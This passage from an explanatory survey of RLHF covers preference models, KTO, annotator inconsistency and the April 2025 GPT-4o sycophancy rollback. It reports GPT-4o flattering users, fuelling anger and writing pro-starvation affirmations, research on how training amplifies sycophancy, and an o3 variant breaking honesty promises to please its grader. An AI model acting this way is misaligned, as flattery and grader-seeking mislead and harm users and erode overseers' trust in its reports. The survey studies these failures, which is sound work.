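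Language models mostly avoid the problem because annotators usually judge one response at a time, and the same training code works under both interpretations. The interpretation does change what the score means. Under partial return, a developer who optimises each reply separately is choosing to ignore the rest of the conversation, whereas under regret, the score already reflects how a reply affects later turns.

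### Changing the question

If people can choose by either standard, a developer might be able to steer them towards the one an algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Showing people each segment's regret or partial return moved their choices towards the quantity shown. So did training people to calculate it, with ten participants in each group.

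Rewording the question had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted choices only slightly towards regret, and that shift was not significant. Each group had nine people.

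The researchers also trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a new game with a spaceship. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not, perhaps because the regret training tired people out. Untrained participants matched the regret model more closely than the group trained in partial return matched that model. This result supports the 2022 finding, although much of the same team ran both studies.

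In the delivery game, every group had learned the same rewards, so the interventions changed measured preferences without changing what people were trying to achieve. Getting people to conform to a model isn't always useful. Participants trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions fitted to their choices led to worse driving than those fitted to untrained people's choices.

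Two papers propose other models. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) replaces the best achievable future with the future the person expects, and shows that an algorithm can infer the person's goals even if that expectation is mistaken. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model that lies between partial return and regret.

### Gains, losses and KTO

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes another way in which choices can depart from a simple comparison of totals. People judge an outcome z as a gain or loss from a reference point z₀. In experiments with monetary gambles, the typical value function was

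(z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25(z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses.

A gain of $100 thus has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this idea into a training objective called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It needs no pairs, only single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. As in DPO, each response has an implicit reward, here r = log[π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)]. The reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_base), the average of that reward over the model's own responses. Training maximises the average of

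λ_D σ(k(r − z₀)) for desirable responses, and λ_U σ(k(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones,

where k sets how quickly the value levels off and the two λs set how much each kind of response counts. (In practice, the developer uses a rough estimate of z₀.)

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a logistic one for numerical stability and set both λs to 1 by default, so losses don't weigh more than gains. These changes remove much of the psychology, leaving the reference point and a value that levels off in both directions.

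Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the responses, and it matched or beat DPO. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical reasoning problems, one model scored 53.5 per cent after KTO and 40.0 per cent after DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5, and replacing the logistic curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0. These results show that the shape of the objective helps training, but not that people judge text the way they judge gambles, which the researchers think is almost certainly false. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) extended the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) applied it to factual accuracy.

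Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned from comparisons. Suppose two responses have scores of 2 and 1, with the reference point at 0. Subtracting 3 from both scores gives −1 and −2, which changes neither the predicted win rate nor the policy that RLHF produces. But the person goes from being pleased with both responses to being disappointed with both.

### Attention that varies from pair to pair

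An even split between two responses can mean that they are equally good. It can also mean that one contains a serious error that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the difference using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another:

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the gap in value the annotator would see after full consideration, and β is the choice sharpness, which now depends on how much attention the annotator gives the pair. The term η is a default lean, for example towards the response displayed first.

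Xing gives a test for whether any single score can fit such data. If one can, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between two scores, so they add up to zero around any loop. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Xing also proved the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, some score fits the data exactly.

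Suppose those scores are an annotator's considered values. B and C have the same layout, so she easily spots what C leaves out. A looks quite different, so comparing it with either takes effort.

| Comparison | Considered gap (Δ) | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The loop adds up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no single score fits all three comparisons. If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison and fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, the scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first, although A is best on reflection and wins both of its comparisons, because B's wide margin over C raises its average win rate above A's. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not correct the order.

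Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good score either. If annotators consistently lean towards confident-sounding text, that lean works like an extra score for style, so the loops still add up to zero and the reward model learns style and quality together. Xing also proved that if the default leans can take any value, the same choices are compatible with every possible set of considered values.

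Xing looked for such patterns in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. The share of the variation in log-odds that no single score could represent was 4.2 per cent, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a perfect fit, but the misfit is small. The misfit may not come from attention, since pooling different people and prompts can also produce cycles.

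### One dataset, several rewards

The van example shows why the choice of model matters even when the predictions agree. A developer who assumes regret can explain people's choices with a reward of −1 point for each step, while one who assumes partial return can explain them equally well with a reward of 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away. Both models predict that people choose segment a 98 per cent of the time, and the van reaches the right place with either reward.

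Suppose a barrier then closes the road. Under the penalty of 1 point per step, the van still scores highest by taking the shortest detour. Under the other reward, pushing against the barrier loses no points, because that used to be the best move. A detour requires steps that lose 2 points each, so the van scores highest by pushing against the barrier forever.

Simulations have produced similar errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who takes a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. An algorithm that assumes she sees both and chooses with some noise infers that the distant reward is not much better. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality did. In a driving simulation from *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a method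 that assumed unlimited attention could not explain an inattentive driver's behaviour by adjusting the reward.

Developers can relax some of these assumptions. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does not assume a particular curve for turning a score gap into a choice probability. That helps if the logistic curve is wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the gap measures reward collected, regret or ease of noticing.

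How accurate a developer's model of human choice needs to be is partly a theoretical question. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small, deliberately constructed error in the model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model does help. Data on choices alone may not be enough to improve it. Using data from a perceptual task, Xing illustrates how response times and eye movements can supply information that the choices leave out.

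## The re-rating study: whether annotators hold the preferences they record

The models of choice described so far assume that an annotator's choice reflects some preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They searched two public datasets for annotators who had scored the same or nearly the same item more than once, reasoning that someone who holds a preference should give roughly the same answer each time.

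### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before language models. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. Converse concluded that many people have no opinion on such issues but answer anyway, and he later called these answers non-attitudes. People may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results a lot.

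Psychologists found that people may lack a settled preference even when they have a basis for judging. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they turned down. A developer could therefore get one ranking by asking annotators to compare two responses and a different ranking by asking them to score each out of 100.

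Wording also affects people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of participants. When they described the same outcomes as deaths rather than lives saved, most people chose the gamble.

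In a 1995 article, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues combined these ideas into four categories of annotation.

| Category | What produces the answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Very different scores for an item that gives no reason to care | Exclude it or give it less weight |
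| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for example through confusion or careless reading | Illogical scores, such as a high mark for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Similar scores over time and across wordings | Train on it |

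Constructed preferences still carry some information. If an annotator picks A over B in three contexts out of four, it can be reasonable to treat her as weakly preferring A. Even a genuine, stable preference can work against the interests of the person who holds it, as the GPT-4o case will show.

### Two datasets with accidental repeats

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online research platform. Two samples roughly matched the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 national studies covered other countries. The participants still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and all spoke English.

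Each participant was meant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They used a scale to capture how strongly people preferred one response to another, and acknowledged that this would make each person's answers noisier.

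Participants often disagreed in their scores. Even the model that American participants chose most often came first only 45 per cent of the time. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans pick the model for everyone, average satisfaction in the US sample stayed about the same, but non-white participants were less satisfied than under a representative panel. A developer has to decide whose views count if such scores reflect real views, though some of the apparent conflict may not exist if the scores are partly guesses.

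For the other dataset, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each of the same 150 prompts helpfully. The scale ran from 0, for a question about Seattle's weather, to 100, for a request for help with trafficking children. A language model had written graded versions of thousands of seed prompts, from benign to plainly harmful. The researchers selected mostly borderline versions, with at most two from the same seed.

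### What the repeats contained

Neither team had planned to measure consistency this way, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to find pairs afterwards. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity between the embeddings of two prompts, where 1 is an exact match. A pair became a candidate if the same annotator had scored both items and the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

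By this test, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that an annotator could justify. More than half of the 136 PRISM pairs involved different responses, usually to the same prompt, and one response may simply have been better. (A robustness check in the same paper gives a rate of 54.9 per cent at the same threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool probably contains many more such mismatches.)

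The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts made equivalent requests in three pairs and that one was more harmful in the other four. In one of those four, both prompts were about children tormenting a cat, but one asked for more graphic detail. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator scored the prompt that the researchers had judged more harmful more than 15 points higher, as a careful annotator should.

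The three equivalent pairs are a cleaner test. On these, 70.8 per cent of score differences were 15 points or less, 12.5 per cent were between 16 and 30, and 16.7 per cent were more than 30. Only 5 per cent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24 per cent did so for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average scores for the two versions were 80 and 65, so annotators tended to score the same version higher. Either the wording swayed many of them, or they saw a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

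In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had exactly the same annotator, prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into their four categories.

| Category | Cases | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", which one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
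| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers relied on their own judgment to sort the cases, including on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result follows almost directly from the method. They looked only at inconsistent pairs, so 57 per cent is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

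PRISM's design also allows simpler explanations. Participants scored opening responses side by side, so the same plain greeting could be the best of one set and the worst of another. In later turns, the same model could produce two identical responses on one screen, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such pairs. Scoring the two differently would be odd, but it would not show that the participant's opinion had changed over time.

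*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent if they had originally called it much better and 59 per cent if they had called it slightly better.

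If we ignore ties, someone who picks her preferred response four times out of five would agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), the same rate as in the retest. The retest is therefore compatible with real but modest preferences. Annotators also repeated strong preferences more consistently than slight ones, as Thurstone's idea of measuring preference through inconsistency would predict.

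### From inconsistent scores to harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent each PluriHarms annotator was, to test whether inconsistency changes a group's verdict. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each theme, they divided the variance of an annotator's scores by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same number of her scores. A ratio near 0 means she scored the theme's prompts alike, and a ratio of 1 means her scores varied as much within the theme as they would in a random selection.

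Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful, using a score of 50 as the cut-off. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

That figure appears to combine two results. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent) flipped when the panels excluded the less consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they excluded the more consistent half. Together these make 28, which is about the reported share.

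Even the smaller number is hard to interpret. Most of the prompts were borderline, so a few votes could change the verdict, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't compare the result with removing half the annotators at random. The ratio may also penalise good judgment. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe, and an annotator who tells them apart will give more varied scores than one who gives them all 90.

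The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered scores, so they don't know whether filtering would improve one. A developer could not easily avoid the inconsistency by selecting annotators for particular traits, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined predicted almost none of it.

Other evidence suggests that the PluriHarms scores reflect something stable about each person. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict people's scores on 50 prompts. Its average error was about 20 points when given the person's own scores on the other 100 prompts, compared with 25 when given the group's averages. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale rather than what she considers harmful.

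### Three readings of "helpful"

An annotator can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. One response explains the rules on unemployment benefits, another offers sympathy, and another lists things to do this week. The developer asks three annotators which is most helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the rules. The second takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the sympathy. The third takes it to mean actionable and picks the list.

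A question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for everyone who answers it. The question here does not, but no consistency check would reveal this. Each of the three annotators would repeat their choice next month, or if the user's message were worded differently. The developer would see three stable preferences and might train a separate model for each person. Yet the annotators might agree about which response is most informative, which is kindest and which is easiest to act on. In that case the developer needs to ask a clearer question, because no rule for combining their answers can fix the problem.

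Finding this kind of failure requires comparing annotators with each other rather than having them rate the same items again. Psychologists use differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups who otherwise answer alike differ on a particular question. Developers can also ask annotators how they understood the instructions. Values and interpretation will not always be easy to separate, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because she values support.

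### Noise models, averaging, inattention and cost

One could reply to Ghafouri and colleagues that richer noise models can already handle these problems. For example, a developer can estimate a separate choice sharpness, β, for each annotator, so that someone with no opinion has a β of 0 and chooses at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that they fail to distinguish cases that need different remedies, such as excluding an answer or rewording a question.

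Suppose 20 people always prefer A to B and 80 have no opinion and guess. A wins 60 per cent of the time, which gives a fitted score gap of 0.41. A hundred people who all weakly prefer A, and each choose it 60 per cent of the time, would produce the same result. As with the divided annotators described earlier, telling the two situations apart requires repeated choices from the same people. Fitting richer noise models therefore requires the kind of data that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to collect.

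Others argue that errors average out over many judgments, and random errors largely do. If annotators accidentally reverse a fifth of all choices, a true win rate of 90 per cent becomes 74 per cent and the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but the better response still comes first. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) saw a similar pattern when training reward models. Randomly reversing between one sixth and one third of the labels halved the average score gap but changed accuracy much less.

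Errors do more harm when they cluster on close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People also waver most on close comparisons, judging by the three-day retest.

Averaging, like Condorcet's jury theorem, also depends on errors being independent. If wording moves everyone's score by 15 points, it moves the average by 15 points too.

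Inattention, rather than missing preferences, might explain much of the evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies varied with content and wording. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of 108 annotators for failing at least one of three checks, and the rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones 7. But passing three checks in a task that typically took 65 minutes doesn't show that someone read every prompt carefully.

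In another of Wu's experiments, fifty participants chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details of the text they had just turned down. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. The original choices may still have reflected real preferences, since a person can prefer a text and then forget which one it was.

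Repeating questions also costs money. The cheapest check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to the $5,000 bill. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to between 15 and 25 per cent, and a full retest after a week or two, with interviews, raises it to more than 50 per cent. Even the cheapest check needs 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to give a reliable estimate. A contractor who judges thousands of responses can easily do that many, but they would at least double the work of someone hired to judge 15.

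## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when users' approval did not track their interests

Even preferences that people really hold can mislead a developer. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

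### What OpenAI changed, tested and withdrew

InstructGPT's training used a single reward model, but by 2025 OpenAI was combining several weighted reward signals. The April update merged several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory and data freshness. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to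 the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows what it changed and when, but it is less sure why the changes made the model sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was more cautious in its fuller account of 2 May, where its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made this worse,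 because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy went away, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which response is more likely. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on the thumbs signal, the candid response scores 0.7 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering response scores 0.2 points higher. If the base model produces both equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of τ = 0.1, the candid response goes from being about 1,100 times as likely as the flattering one to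 about a seventh as likely.

The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had also been trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that training for warmth can make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

### Whether people favour agreement

Researchers had already looked for this bias in annotators' choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, then checked which features predicted annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.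 Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

They also used 266 misconceptions to test how often annotators and a reward model prefer persuasive falsehoods to corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a response that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures don't describe ordinary responses. Crowd workers usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a reply to someone else and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, it was probably because the falsehood convinced them, not because it flattered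 them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who received the flattery themselves. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person for intending to clean up.

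The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, randomly giving each participant replies that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had found at fault in a conflict, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation, in points on seven-point scales.

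| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as a person's or an AI's | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

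Writing the replies in a neutral style did not significantly reduce their effect on people's judgment, nor did knowing that an AI wrote them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones.

A reward model trained on these ratings would favour replies that affirm people, including those whom Reddit users had found at fault. The study included no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap in quality ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. This makes little difference to a reward model, because the affirming reply is rated higher either way. A more serious limitation is that no crowd had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, so some participants may have been right not to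 apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the experiment, not what they went on to do.

Evidence from existing training data is weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded 41,783 examples from three datasets, distinguishing deserved from undeserved agreement with users' claims. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

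The datasets diverged on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they press thumbs-up. The datasets differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that whether people prefer flattery depends on whom the developer asks and what they are judging.

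### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if and only if the base model's agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/τ) than its corrections. Training reweights each response by this factor.

Suppose the base model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing responses score 1 point higher than corrections. After training with τ = 1, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.5 it agrees 65 per cent of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it agrees almost always. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, training with τ = 1 reduces agreement to 8 per cent.

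Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing responses score lower on average, if a few of them score high enough. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses score 1 point below the corrections, and the tenth scores 5 points above them. Very light training then makes agreement rarer, because the average agreeing response scores below the corrections. But at τ = 1 the model produces the high-scoring tenth so often that agreement rises from 20 to 79 per cent.

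To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so optimisation can reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores corrections higher. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training, and others decreased when the researchers picked the highest-scoring response.

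Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at the base model's rate. If the reward gap is a uniform 1 point, the penalty is 1 point. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do when they give a thumbs up or down, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to favour answers that confirm it.

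Training can also teach a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training broke a promise to be honest 87 per cent of the time when taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

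### Choice, preference and value

OpenAI treated users' approval of the update as evidence that it was good for those users. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer.

Amartya Sen criticised that idea in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that a choice reveals a preference only if we already assume something about why the person made it. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they stay silent out of loyalty to a moral code, an observer who infers their preferences from their choices will get them wrong. A thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way, since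 the user may have found the response accurate or kind, or may have enjoyed the praise.

People sometimes wish they had different preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. In *Against Parsimony* (1984), Albert Hirschman used such preferences about one's own preferences, or metapreferences, to distinguish tastes, such as liking apples more than pears, from values, which people argue about with others and with themselves. If someone enjoys ChatGPT's praise for a business plan but wishes they didn't need it, a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise objects that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

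*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a ranking that leaves those out gives little idea of what they would want next time. A single score also assumes that a person can always trade one value against another. In the paper's example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good.

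They accept that scores work for narrow tasks where people willingly make such trade-offs, like buying groceries. For a general assistant, they propose that the people it affects negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role. We similarly judge doctors by more than how much their patients liked the appointment. By such a standard, GPT-4o could be a bad assistant even if every user gave it a thumbs-up.

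This criticism applies less to InstructGPT than to ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, which came with no written criteria. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, annotators often judge something specific, such as how well a response follows instructions, and OpenAI's written criteria for InstructGPT already amounted to a rough standard for an assistant. Under the proposal, the people affected will still disagree about what a good assistant does. Asking them about principles instead of responses, as Anthropic and OpenAI have tried, also requires a way to combine their answers.

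### Informed preferences and paternalism

Defenders of preferences can reply that OpenAI measured the wrong ones. The economist John Harsanyi thought that the preferences that should count are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Few people who knew their business plan was failing would want to hear it was brilliant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend using such informed preferences where possible.

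The incident gives this reply some support. Users complained about the update, and OpenAI was monitoring their feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the update. OpenAI might have learned of those objections earlier by asking better questions. A developer could ask people a month later how the advice turned out, or show them the other side of a conflict before they rate a reply. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that might not be enough. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the people whose judgment suffered were also more eager to return.

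No one can observe a fully informed preference, though, so developers have to estimate it and may mistake their own opinions for what users would want on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, and that it is unclear which should have authority. An AI system can also change what people want, so a user who has grown used to praise may sincerely ask for more.

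Overriding what people choose also risks paternalism. Someone who is grieving may want comfort rather than analysis, and know what she is asking for. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one company's view of what is good for people would affect a great many of them. OpenAI responded by letting users choose among several personalities. That suits matters of taste, such as whether replies are blunt or gentle. It works less well when someone asks whether a medicine is safe, or who was at fault in a quarrel, where the other person has a stake in the answer but cannot rate it.

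A user can also tell ChatGPT in advance to point out her mistakes even when she seems to want praise. Her considered wishes then take priority over her reaction in the moment, and OpenAI doesn't have to decide what is good for her. But this doesn't help people who never write such an instruction, so the developer still has to choose a default. Other kinds of personalisation can increase unwarranted agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, it rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

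## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: how a reward model combines disagreement

When OpenAI combined several reward signals for GPT-4o, it had to choose how much weight to give each one. A developer can also pool different kinds of judgment in one dataset and fit a single reward model to it, so the fitting procedure determines the trade-off between them. Anthropic did this in 2022, and other researchers later used its dataset to study the rule the procedure follows.

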